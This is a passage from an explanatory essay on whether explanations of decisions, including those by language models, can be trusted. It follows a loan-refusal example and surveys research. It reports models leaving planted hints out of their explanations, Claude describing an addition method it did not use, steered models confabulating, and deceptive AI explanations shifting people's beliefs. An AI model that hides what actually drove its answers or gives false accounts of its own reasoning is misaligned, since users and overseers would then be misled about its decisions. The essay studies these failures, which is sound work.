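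Young repeated the experiment on 12 models that anyone can download and run. Each model answered 498 questions on academic subjects, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint. One kind only reordered the options, so Young left it out of the main analysis. With the other five, the models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of the total.

Young then measured how often the explanation acknowledged the hint in two ways. In the first, another language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint or just mentioned it. In the second, software searched for telltale phrases such as "the professor believes", and a panel of three language models judged the explanations that the search didn't flag. The overall acknowledgment rate was 69.7% by the first method and 82.6% by the second.

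| Model | Developer | Judge (%) | Phrase search and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | DeepSeek | 89.9 | 97.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 84.9 | 94.7 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | Allen Institute for AI | 81.0 | 71.9 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | StepFun | 75.3 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 74.8 | 94.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | MiniMax | 73.1 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Alibaba | 68.3 | 98.9 |
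| ERNIE-4.5-21B | Baidu | 62.8 | 75.1 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | Nvidia | 60.9 | 67.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | Allen Institute for AI | 56.9 | 80.2 |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 56.3 | 66.5 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | ByteDance | 39.7 | 37.1 |

Model size explains almost none of this variation. Young's figure of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 is nearly double the 39% that Chen and colleagues found for a model of the same name. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and his judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement. So it makes little sense to quote one figure as a model's rate of honest explanation.

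The kind of hint mattered too:

| What the hint said | Judge (%) | Phrase search and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| A tag in the question names this as the answer key | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4 | 88.4 |

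The two methods disagree most about the professor. A likely reason is that the models nearly always mentioned the professor's opinion but often presented the answer as the result of their own reasoning. In those cases, they mentioned the real cause without saying that it influenced the answer.

The models acknowledged the stolen answer key more often than any other hint by the judge's count, and more often than any except the professor's opinion by the other method. If they were hiding whatever looked bad, they should have mentioned it least. Young cites a similar result from Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. These results look more like a habit of mentioning only what is odd than like concealment. That doesn't help Ana much, because a lender's model might not treat her age as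 odd, and so might not mention it.

Applicants will also probably see only the final answer, not the chain of thought. A rougher keyword count by Young suggests that final answers seldom mention the hints. On average, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. The count doesn't establish Young's conclusion that models recognise the influence and suppress it, because the models were told to select exactly one answer, and a short reply to a multiple-choice question leaves out nearly everything.

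*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) moves the hint from the question into the model's reasoning. For a question where Einstein is an expected answer, the researchers inserted a thought telling the model to avoid him. Some of the thoughts gave a mild reason, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had taken up his name, while others were outrageous and declared a hatred of humans. As the title indicates, the inserted thoughts affected the models' answers, but the models didn't disclose them, even though the thoughts were easy to find in their own reasoning.

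### Reading the answer before the explanation

Some experiments use a planted hint to show that an explanation left something out. In others, researchers look inside the model to see whether it had reached its answer before it wrote any reasoning.

A language model's intermediate results, as it processes text, are long lists of numbers called activations. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) recorded the activations of five fairly small models immediately before the models began reasoning about yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. The researchers averaged the activations from the questions a model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted the "no" average from the "yes" average. The difference gives a direction from "no" towards "yes" in the space of activations. For each new question,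 they measured how closely the model's activations lined up with that direction and used this to predict its answer.

They scored the predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case lines up better than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. Every model scored at least 0.988 on questions about anachronisms and about acceptable social behaviour. On the sports questions, scores ranged from 0.808 to 0.961. In those tasks, the answer was largely predictable before the model wrote any of its reasoning.

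Cox and colleagues then tested whether this direction affects the answer or is only correlated with it. They steered the model as it wrote, adding a multiple of the "yes" direction to its activations or subtracting it to push towards "no". This changed answers more often than steering by the same amount in unrelated directions.

Steering also changed the model's reasoning. In one example about the footballer Lionel Messi, the model normally began with a true statement and answered correctly. After steering, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and used this to support the wrong answer. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation. In other cases, the model's premises were true but its conclusion didn't follow from them. Sometimes, more often under strong steering, the premises were false and the conclusion didn't follow either.

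Cox and colleagues point out two limits to these results. They steered the model throughout its response, including where it gave its answer, so they may partly have influenced the answer directly. When they tried the method on one reasoning model, they had some success in predicting its answers but little in changing them.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with reasoning models. They studied a model's decision whether to call a tool (another piece of software it can use). They could read this decision from the activations with high confidence, in some cases before the model produced any reasoning. Steering reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test. When a decision changed, the chain of thought often gave reasons for the new decision rather than against it.

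A model can also depend on an answer that its text avoids mentioning. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a model questions with their answers and had it write reasoning that led from one to the other. Telling it not to reveal the answer until the end reduced the number of words it took from the answer, but made its choice of each next word depend more on having seen the answer. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who are told not to think of something and have to keep it in mind to avoid it. Similarly, if a manager forbids a model to mention age, the letter it writes may not mention age even though age influenced what it says.

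The best-known example of a model misdescribing its own method comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated that the total was somewhere in the low nineties. Another worked out that the last digit was 5, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. The model combined these results to get 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, in which you add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

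That is a correct way to add 36 and 59, and the model's training data presumably included many descriptions of it. In Evans and colleagues' terms, the model gave a good rationalising explanation but a false process explanation. Someone who asks "how did you get that?" is asking for the process, but a model trained on human writing might well treat the question as a request to show that 95 is right. The model's answer resembles those of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who described how people generally choose stockings.

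### Tasks that need the written reasoning

In some tasks the model can't find the answer without writing out its reasoning. One such task in Cox and colleagues' study was logical deduction, where the model decides whether a conclusion follows from certain premises. Their predictions from the activations were much weaker here, scoring from 0.688 to 0.878. Gemma 2 9B, one of the larger models, got 65.4% of these questions right without written reasoning and 89.6% with it. The model was apparently working out much of the answer as it wrote.

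Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, selected tasks, including calendar arithmetic, that a small model got right less than 20% of the time without a chain of thought and more than 90% of the time with one. They also propose a measure of how far an answer depends on the reasoning. Let p be the probability that the model gives its answer after writing its reasoning, and q the probability that it gives the same answer when told not to reason. Then

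necessity = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q).

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, necessity is about 0.91. If both are 0.9, necessity is zero, and the model could have given the same answer without the explanation.

Deciding Ana's application was probably one of the easy tasks. Lender B's rule only requires checking her age, so a model that had learned it could reach "refuse" before it wrote anything. Written reasoning is most likely to show how the model actually reached its answer when the problem is hard, and many of the decisions people want explained are not hard in that way.

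However, reasoning can change a model's answer even when the model could have answered without it. In the study by Cox and colleagues, removing the chain of thought seldom changed the answers. But when the researchers replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake, every model changed its answer on more than half of the anachronism questions.

### Leaving out a cause and stating a false one

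Most of the planted-hint results may show incomplete explanations rather than false ones, since no explanation lists every cause. If a model works through a chemistry problem and a professor's opinion decides between two close answers, the chemistry may still be a large part of the reason. Nisbett and Wilson made the same concession about their shoppers. Young also cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that a chain of thought can be very useful for detecting bad behaviour even if it doesn't reflect everything that happens inside the model.

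In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that an explanation can have a real connection to a model's answer and still omit part of what produced it. They used a tool that separates a model's activations into features, which they treat as concepts, and found the concepts that were active both when the model answered directly and when it wrote out its reasoning first. Deleting these shared concepts made the model's answer less likely, while deleting the same number of other active concepts had almost no effect. The answer given after reasoning therefore drew on some of the same concepts as the direct answer, but the chain of thought didn't always mention the important ones.

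The objection is fair against anyone who counts every unmentioned hint as a falsehood, but it doesn't help much when an explanation omits the cause that made the difference. In the planted-hint experiments, the model had given a different answer without the hint, so a reader who takes the chemistry to be the whole explanation will be wrong about why the answer changed. Lender B's letter has the same kind of omission. The objection also doesn't cover the statement that Messi is a basketball player or the account of carrying the 1, which are false rather than incomplete.

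### Whether the model knew

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that a model has no way to identify the reasons for its answers. When a user asks for an explanation, the model predicts more text without examining the calculations that produced the answer. If it has no access to facts about its activations or training data, it can't report them. Sarkar argues that requesting the answer and explanation together may improve the answer, but the model still produces the explanation by predicting text.

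Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they are supposed to explain. He thinks even the word "rationalisation" implies too much self-examination by the model. As an example of the harm exoplanations can do, he describes the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which told them the cases were real. Sarkar proposes that a chatbot say it can't explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its answer and label them as arguments.

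The argument shows that a fluent explanation is no evidence of self-knowledge. It doesn't show that self-knowledge is impossible, because it depends on the assumption that the model can't use information about its earlier processing, which researchers can test. Even without that information, a model could explain itself correctly quite often, as people do, if the real cause is the one anybody would expect. A single explanation can't establish whether a model's account of itself correctly predicts what it will do in other cases.

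None of these experiments shows whether the models knew their real reasons. Planted hints show that something influenced the answer and that the explanation left it out. If the chain of thought mentions the professor and the final answer doesn't, the model had the information available but may not have identified it as the cause. Reading the answer from the activations shows that the model had largely settled on it in advance, but not that it registered this or that anything in the model contradicted the reasons it went on to write. Grassi and colleagues could at least ask their participants afterwards what they had noticed and compare the replies with their pupil measurements, but asking a language model the same question only produces another explanation.

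## Why one explanation cannot show whether it is honest

Ana has only her letter, and lenders A, B, C and D would all have sent her the same one. A short argument shows that even a careful reader may be unable to tell from such a letter that a lender is dishonest, and two computer scientists proved a version of this in 2019.

### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Ana sees her own details, the decision and the explanation, and nothing else.
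2. Whatever the decision, some permitted rule would have produced it. (A permitted rule ignores everything the lender isn't allowed to use, such as age.)
3. An explanation that follows from this permitted rule passes every check Ana can make.

If all three are true, Ana has the same evidence whether the lender used the permitted rule to make its decision or only to explain it.

The first premise is true of most people who get a refusal. It would be false if Ana had a 35-year-old neighbour with the same income and debts as hers who got a loan from the same lender, but then she would have two cases to compare.

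The second premise is more plausible than it looks, because the rule has to match only one decision. A minimum income of 30,000 explains why Ana was refused. It wouldn't explain the refusal of a 62-year-old who earns 100,000, but a rule that requires ten years at the same address might.

The third premise depends on what Ana can check. She knows that her income is below 30,000, as the letter states, and that a low income is a reason to refuse a loan. She can't check whether the lender refuses everyone else who earns less than 30,000. If the letter had said her income was below 25,000, she would have known it was wrong, but not whether the lender was lying or had mixed up two files. An explanation can fail Ana's checks, but passing them doesn't show that it is honest.

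### The bouncer problem

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares an online service to a bouncer at a club. The bouncer turns people away because of the colour of their skin, which is illegal, so he gives them a false reason, such as that they are wearing the wrong shoes. Can someone he turns away tell from this reason alone that he is lying?

To make the question exact, they divide the facts about each person into two groups. The discriminatory facts are whatever the service doesn't want to admit using. It may want to hide them because the law forbids their use, but also to protect a trade secret, avoid bad press or stop people from gaming the system. All the other facts are legitimate. If l stands for a person's legitimate facts and d for the discriminatory ones, a decision rule C is legitimate when

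C(l, d) = C(l, d′) for every l, d and d′.

A rule passes this test if changing the discriminatory facts never changes the decision about anyone. Lender A's rule passes for age, but Lender B's fails because B would have accepted Ana at 59.

Le Merrer and Trédan treat an explanation as the claim "if a, then b", where a is the stated reason and b is the decision. If the claim holds for everyone, and a includes nothing discriminatory, then discrimination didn't decide the case. People therefore expect explanations to expose discrimination. But an applicant can confirm only that a and b are both true of her. She would need to see other cases to find out whether a always leads to b.

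One explanation is never enough to show whether it is honest, because a legitimate rule can be constructed to fit any single decision about any applicant. Suppose a lender refuses Ana. A rule that refuses people with exactly her legitimate facts and accepts everyone else would refuse her, and it is legitimate because it never looks at age. A lender that used this rule could honestly base its explanation on it. A lender that used a different rule could give Ana the same explanation. Her details, the refusal and the reason would be the same in both cases, so no test of them can tell the two lenders apart.

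That rule is absurd, and Le Merrer and Trédan admit that the explanation would amount to "because it is specifically you". They use it only because the proof needs a rule that is certain to exist, and there are many others. Suppose the only legitimate facts are whether someone earns more than 30,000 and whether they owe more than 5,000. There are then four kinds of applicant, and a rule can accept or refuse each kind, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules, eight of which refuse applicants of Ana's kind.

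However many facts there are, half of all the legitimate rules fit Ana's refusal, and the other half would have fitted an acceptance. This is because every legitimate rule has an opposite, which accepts everyone the first rule refuses and refuses everyone it accepts, and exactly one rule in each pair refuses Ana.

The count gives every rule the same weight, and many of the rules are silly, so it doesn't show that a dishonest lender has an even chance of finding a good excuse. One of the eight, for example, refuses both applicants like Ana and people with high incomes and small debts, but accepts everybody in between. The proof also doesn't show how many lenders deceive people. Le Merrer and Trédan apply it to a button Facebook has offered that explains why a user is seeing an advertisement. They call their result a formal proof of why such explanations can't be trusted, but it proves only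 that a user can't verify them. A separate study by Andreou and colleagues provided the evidence that Facebook's explanations were incomplete and sometimes misleading.

It is hard to get around the proof by demanding better explanations, because Le Merrer and Trédan already hold the service to strict standards. It must explain every decision, and each explanation must fit both the person and the outcome. A service that was allowed to leave things out could lie more easily.

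Their question is whether the explanation is true of the decision, but the result also applies to whether the lender believed it. Lender C's staff trusted their tool, while lender B's staff knew the explanation was false, and Ana's letter does not help tell the two lenders apart.

### What a convenient reason is worth as evidence

Probability theory gives the same result in another form. The likelihood ratio is the probability of some evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Multiplying the odds a person held before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds she should hold afterwards.

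Suppose Ana believes that one lender in four has a secret age rule, so the odds that hers has one are 1 to 3. Lender A sends the income letter to everyone it refuses. Suppose lender B sends it to everyone over 60 who earns less than 30,000. Either lender was certain to send Ana the letter, so the likelihood ratio is one and the letter leaves her odds at 1 to 3.

In practice the ratio may not be exactly one. The proof shows that a dishonest lender can send the same letter as an honest one, but not that it will do so equally often. If honest lenders cite income in 40% of refusals like Ana's, and dishonest lenders cite it in 80% because people rarely argue with it, the ratio would be 2. Ana's odds that the lender is dishonest would then rise to 2 to 3, a probability of 40%, so a very convenient reason would count slightly against the lender. But Ana doesn't know these percentages, and a dishonest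 lender that did could give each reason as often as honest lenders do.

An admission against the lender's interest is much better evidence. Suppose the letter said "we refused you because you are over 60". A lender with a secret age rule would rarely write this, and a lender without one would do so even less often, because it would invite a complaint about a rule it doesn't have. If one in 50 lenders with the rule and one in 5,000 without it would send such a letter, the letter is 100 times as likely to come from a given lender if it has the rule. Ana's odds that her lender has the rule therefore rise from 1:3 to 100:3, a probability of about 97%.

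A damaging admission suggests honesty only if the reader knows what the explainer would prefer not to say. A lender might confess to a small fault, such as a careless clerk, to hide a larger one. With language models, it is even less clear which admissions are damaging, since the models in Young's experiment readily acknowledged a stolen answer key.

Concern for its reputation could also keep an explainer honest. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, point out that people come to trust an expert whose explanations repeatedly prove right, and that the expert then has something to lose by giving a false one. But this requires a long relationship and some way to test what the expert says. Ana may never apply to this lender again, and she can't test its letter.

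### Whether there is one true reason to lie about

So far we have assumed that there is a real reason for Ana to discover. Lender B clearly has one, since its rule fits on one line. Bordt and colleagues argue that decisions made by a complicated model generally don't. They say that even an expert who could examine every part of the model would find no unique true reason for a decision, only several ways to summarise how the model behaves in similar cases.

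One test used a model that predicts from American census records whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars. Four explanation methods, using the same data, explained the model's prediction for the same person. One version of SHAP gave a lot of weight to the person's age. DiCE, a method based on counterfactuals, gave the most weight to capital gains. The other two produced different patterns again.

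Even a single method can give many explanations of the same decision. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every individual in a well-known set of German credit records, which has 20 facts about each borrower. They know of no principled way to choose between these explanations.

Explanations also depend on which model the lender built. Bordt and colleagues trained two models on the German data, with accuracies of 76% and 74%. For a typical borrower, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the first model also worked for the second, even though both had made the same decision. In another test, two models that predict the progress of diabetes agreed on 94% of cases, but their explanations for a patient they agreed about could be quite different. SHAP's explanations of a breast cancer model with 96% accuracy were also hard to distinguish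 from its explanations of the same kind of model trained on random diagnoses.

Much of this matters only when the explainer and the reader want different things. Engineers fixing their own model can try four methods and learn something from each. But a bank that has refused a customer can send her whichever result it likes best, as lender E's officer did.

One could object that the four methods disagree because they measure different things. Bordt and colleagues anticipate this and answer that it is their point, since nothing obliges a lender to measure one thing rather than another. That is a good answer to anyone who expects "the reason" to be a single fact, but it doesn't show that there are no facts about the decision. If an extra 5,000 in income would have saved an application, and so would 4,000 less debt, then both statements are true. A hundred such counterfactuals could all be true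 of the model, but nothing would make any one of them the reason.

A lender can therefore still lie about a complicated model, because many statements about it are plainly true or false. Someone who can run the model could check all of these:

- "With an income of 30,000 you would have got the loan." Enter the higher income, leave everything else alone, and see whether the decision changes.
- "We refuse everyone who earns less than 30,000." A single accepted applicant with a lower income proves this false.
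- "Age played no part." This is false if changing someone's age, and nothing else, ever changes the decision.

Checking the last claim takes more than one test. Suppose lender B refuses a 62-year-old who earns 15,000. B would still refuse him if he were 59, because his income is also too low, but that doesn't show that B ignores age. The checker has to vary age at other incomes as well. The claim means that the lender's rule is legitimate in Le Merrer and Trédan's sense, and one applicant whose age changes the outcome is enough to disprove it. A lender that knows of such an applicant and still writes "age played no part" is lying, even if nobody could give the true reason for refusing Ana.

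If Bordt and colleagues are right, complexity makes it easier to mislead people without lying, because a lender may have a hundred true counterfactuals to choose from. It also makes "the reason was" harder to say honestly, because the phrase suggests there was only one reason.

### Respectable reasons for racist decisions

Half of all possible rules would fit any given decision, but a dishonest explainer needs a reason that people will accept. Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, measured how often such a reason is available. They used records of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, whom the authorities had assessed with COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether someone will reoffend.

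They compared four systems, each of which sorted 1,235 of these people into low and high risk. The first used the COMPAS predictions. The second used race alone. The third used the record of who reoffended within two years, so it was always right. The fourth sorted people at random.

For each decision, Zhou and Joachims looked for a justification based on one or two facts from the person's criminal record and current charge. They excluded race, sex and age. A justification was a statement that people with those facts had reoffended significantly more or less often than arrested people in general. The statement also had to hold among 4,937 other people in the same records, so that a sceptical recipient could confirm it.

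| How the system decided | Decisions with a usable justification (%) |
|---|---|
| COMPAS predictions | 91.5 |
| Race alone | 88.2 |
| Perfect foresight | 91.7 |
| At random | 83.2 |

For 846 people, or 68.5%, there was a usable justification for calling them low risk and another for high risk. Any system could have defended its decision about them. Allowing a third fact made almost no difference.

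Respectable reasons are plentiful partly because the explainer can choose from many combinations of facts. Some groups will have unusual reoffending rates just by chance, and the recipient sees one comparison without knowing how many the explainer went through to find it. The same person can also resemble both people who reoffend and people who don't, for example by having many past convictions but a minor current charge.

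A usable justification was available for 91.5% of the COMPAS decisions and 88.2% of the racist system's, so finding that one exists favours COMPAS by a likelihood ratio of only roughly 1.04. The lack of one favours the racist system by about 1.4, since it happened in 11.8% of that system's decisions and 8.5% of COMPAS's. This is still weak evidence, and an explainer with no good justification for a decision could send a bad one.

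The study was a simulation, so no real defendants saw the justifications. Zhou and Joachims assumed that people would accept a reason that was simple, relevant and verifiable. Their racist system is also cruder than any a real agency is likely to build. But they expect that justifications would be even easier to find if records held more facts about each person.

The study is a problem for Babic and colleagues, who want people to demand justifications instead of causes. A justification for one decision is worth little if a system that looks only at race can supply one almost nine times out of ten. They also ask for a defence of overall outcomes, which would be a harder test and one that sorting by race would presumably fail.

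### How readers respond to misleading explanations

According to the logical argument, a reader can't detect a well-made false explanation. Experiments suggest that many people believe such explanations rather than suspend judgement.

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 589 people each rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, an AI system labelled the headline true or false, and participants could revise their answer. Some participants saw only this verdict, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early large language model. Some verdicts were deliberately wrong, and any explanations shown with them defended the wrong answer.

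A wrong verdict with no explanation raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. People who scored well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly better protected.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison. They suggest that deceptive explanations may benefit from the novelty and emotional content that help fake news spread. Another possible cause is that people who had already guessed right had little left to change when an honest explanation agreed with them, while a deceptive one gave them a reason to change their ratings a lot. The MIT Media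 Lab's project web page, *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation*, also lists a paper whose title describes deceptive AI systems as "just as convincing as honest" ones. The safer conclusion is that deceptive explanations can persuade people about as well as honest ones, not that they have an advantage.

All these results come from the published version of the study. An earlier preprint, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), reports 1,192 participants because it also includes people who rated trivia statements.

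Participants did find explanations less convincing when they didn't logically support the verdict. This fits the argument about Ana's letter, since she can check whether a reason supports a refusal but not whether the lender acted on it. However, these explanations were about whether a headline was true, which participants could have looked up elsewhere, not about how the AI system had reached its verdict.

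In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested explanations of a decision system itself. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model should and shouldn't use to help judges decide on bail. The students objected most strongly to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider whether a defendant had previously been in jail and had failed to turn up in court.

Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted. They divided 41 of the students into four groups and showed one group the model's actual rules. Each of the other groups saw one of three explanations, all of which matched at least 97% of the model's decisions. The researchers asked everyone whether they would trust the model enough to put it into use.

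| What the students saw | Mentioned race and gender? | Mentioned jail and missed court dates? | Would trust the model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 9.1 |
| First explanation | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| Second explanation | No | No | 70 |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 88 |

The groups had only about ten people each, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between roughly 10% and 70% or more is too large to dismiss. The students' reasons suggest that they mainly looked for race and gender and were reassured when they didn't find them. The researchers had even warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

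These students had more to go on than Ana does. Their explanations covered the whole model rather than one case, and agreed with nearly all of its decisions. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even complete agreement wouldn't be enough. Suppose everyone over 60 draws a pension and nobody younger does. A lender that refuses people over 60 could say it refuses pensioners, and this explanation would match its decision on every real applicant. Only an imaginary applicant, such as a 62-year-old without a pension or a 40-year-old with one, would show the difference. The match is rarely this exact in real records, but a model can often infer a forbidden fact from permitted ones, such as race from a postcode.

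### Showing people the rule itself

Most students who saw the model's own rules rejected it, which supports Cynthia Rudin's preference for readable models. Such a model doesn't need a separate explanation, so nobody can swap in a false one. If lender B had sent Ana its actual rule, she would have known that her age had decided the case. Much of what Bordt and colleagues say about complicated models also doesn't apply to a readable one, because people can follow its rules from the facts to the decision.

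Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested such models when the explainer and the reader have opposing interests. The law students faced no such opponent, and the researchers told them truthfully which rules they were looking at.

Ana would have to take the lender's word that the published rule is the one it used. Lender B could publish lender A's rule on its website, and everything Ana could check would fit, because she earns less than 30,000 and the published rule refuses her. The argument about single explanations applies to a published rule as well as a letter, because both are statements by the lender about how it decides. A reader has to know that the model she sees is the one the lender used.

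Computer scientists have worked on a similar problem in cloud computing, where customers pay a company to store data or do calculations on distant machines. The company can return each result with a mathematical proof that it did the work properly, which the customer can check without repeating the work. Le Merrer and Trédan suggested that lenders and other services might one day have to prove their explanations in the same way, though in 2019 they knew of no method for doing this. For Ana, such a proof would have to show that the published rule, applied to her details, produced her refusal. It would also have to show that the lender had fixed one rule for all applicants. Otherwise the lender could choose a different permitted rule for each person it wanted to refuse, and prove each time that it had followed that rule.

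Even a proof of this kind wouldn't show why the lender chose the rule. A lender that wanted to avoid older customers could refuse anyone whose main income is a pension. It could publish that rule, apply it to everyone and prove that it had done so. Ana would then have a faithful explanation of her refusal, but she wouldn't know whether the lender chose the rule because pensions predict missed payments or because they predict age.

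## Comparing many explanations with many decisions

Ben is 45 and, like Ana, earns 28,000 a year and owes 10,000. He applies to the same four lenders. Lender A refuses him because his income is below 30,000. Lenders B, C and D give him the loan because they refuse only people who are 60 or over or earn less than 20,000. If one of those three sent Ana her letter, Ben's loan shows that the letter misled her, which she could not have found out from the letter alone.

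### Why Ben's loan counts against Ana's letter

In the 1995 article *Giving Reasons*, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer pointed out that a reason is more general than the case it explains. An income below 30,000 can be the reason for refusing Ana only if such an income counts against applicants in general. A lender that gives this reason commits itself to treating other people on low incomes the same way. A lender that refuses Ana without giving a reason makes no such commitment for Ben's loan to contradict.

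The commitment may allow exceptions. A lender could hold a low income against people but overlook it in customers who have repaid an earlier loan. A lender that makes such an exception should be able to name something that Ben has and Ana lacks. Lenders B, C and D can't do this without mentioning age, because age is the only difference between the two applications.

Ben's case distinguishes lender A from the other three, but it doesn't distinguish B, C and D from one another, because all three refused Ana, sent her the same letter and accepted Ben. The comparison shows that the explanation was false, but it doesn't show whether anyone at the lender knew that.

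### Incoherent pairs

Le Merrer and Trédan use the term "incoherent pair" for two people, like Ana and Ben, who are alike in every permitted respect but receive different decisions. In the notation of the bouncer problem, the pair is (l, d) and (l, d′), with the same permitted facts l, different forbidden facts d and d′, and C(l, d) ≠ C(l, d′). A rule has at least one incoherent pair if and only if it depends on a forbidden fact.

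If a rule ignores age, two people who differ only in age always get the same decision. Anyone who finds an incoherent pair has therefore proved that the rule doesn't ignore age.

If a rule has no incoherent pairs, people who differ only in age always get the same decision. A second rule that treats every applicant as a 40-year-old, but is otherwise identical, would therefore make the same decision about everyone. The second rule doesn't use anyone's real age, so the first rule's decisions don't depend on age either. Any rule whose decisions do depend on age must therefore have at least one incoherent pair.

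The incoherent pair may not exist among real applicants. If a permitted fact, such as drawing a pension, always goes with age, every incoherent pair includes an imaginary person. The proof also assumes a single fixed rule. A lender could refuse Ana on Friday, relax its income limit on Monday, and then accept Ben, without considering age at all.

An incoherent pair must match on every permitted fact, including any that the lender hasn't disclosed. Refuting a stated reason doesn't require a complete match. If Ben had lived at his address longer than Ana had at hers, and the lender was allowed to consider this, they would no longer be an incoherent pair. But his loan would still disprove the claim that the lender refuses everyone who earns less than 30,000.

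Explanations can also contradict one another. Le Merrer and Trédan describe a club that admits people in disguise if they are under 60 and turns them away if they are older. To hide the role of age, the club explains each decision with a copy of its rule that leaves out the question about age and keeps only the branch that applies to that visitor. The bouncer tells an older visitor "we do not let in disguised people" and a younger one "we allow disguised people". Each explanation fits the decision that visitor received, but no single rule could have produced both explanations.

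### How many pairs it takes

Anti-discrimination groups have long tested bouncers by sending several people who differ only in a trait such as skin colour. To see how well this would work on a credit model, Le Merrer and Trédan (2020), in the journal version of their paper, trained 30 small neural networks on 24 facts about each of 1,000 German bank customers. The networks sorted customers into good and bad risks and were right about 77% of the time. Nobody had designed them to discriminate, but their data included four facts that the researchers treated as forbidden: age, employment, foreign status, and a combined entry for sex and personal status.

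For each network, the researchers set aside 50 customers and gave each one the forbidden facts of the other 49 in turn, changing nothing else. This made 2,450 comparisons. Whenever the network's decision changed, they had found an incoherent pair.

If a fraction p of such pairs is incoherent, the chance that n independently chosen pairs include no incoherent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep this chance to 1% or less, a tester needs at least ln 0.01 / ln(1 − p) pairs.

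| Forbidden facts changed | Decisions that changed (%) | Pairs needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and personal status | 0.27 | 1,703 |
| Age | 1.40 | 327 |
| Employment | 1.86 | 245 |
| Foreign status | 2.27 | 201 |
| All four together | 4.25 | 106 |

The last column follows from the formula. Le Merrer and Trédan give higher numbers for 99% confidence, from 160 to 2,555, but these fit 99.9% confidence, with the figures for age and employment apparently swapped.

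The networks also differed a lot. For age, the standard deviation was 1.65 percentage points, more than the average, so testing a network with a weaker age effect would take many more pairs. A tester who finds nothing after 327 pairs can conclude only that age probably changes fewer than 1.4% of decisions, not that the lender ignores age.

Less realistic applications worked better. When the researchers gave one forbidden fact a random value, such as any age from 18 to 100, 8.09% of decisions changed. But a lender might recognise such applications as fakes. It could also limit how many applications it accepts from one person, which would stop most testers well before they reached 100 pairs.

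Heavy discrimination is much easier to expose. Suppose half of a lender's younger applicants get loans and older applicants succeed at 80% of that rate, the threshold the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission advocates for this kind of disparity. Suppose also that every older applicant who succeeds would have succeeded if younger. Then 40% of older applicants get loans, so 10% of pairs that differ only in age are incoherent, and 44 pairs are enough to find an incoherent one with 99% confidence. Lender B never lends to anyone over 60, so every younger person it accepts would form an incoherent pair with an older person who had the same income and debts. Ana therefore needs to compare her case with only one like Ben's.

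### Pooling letters

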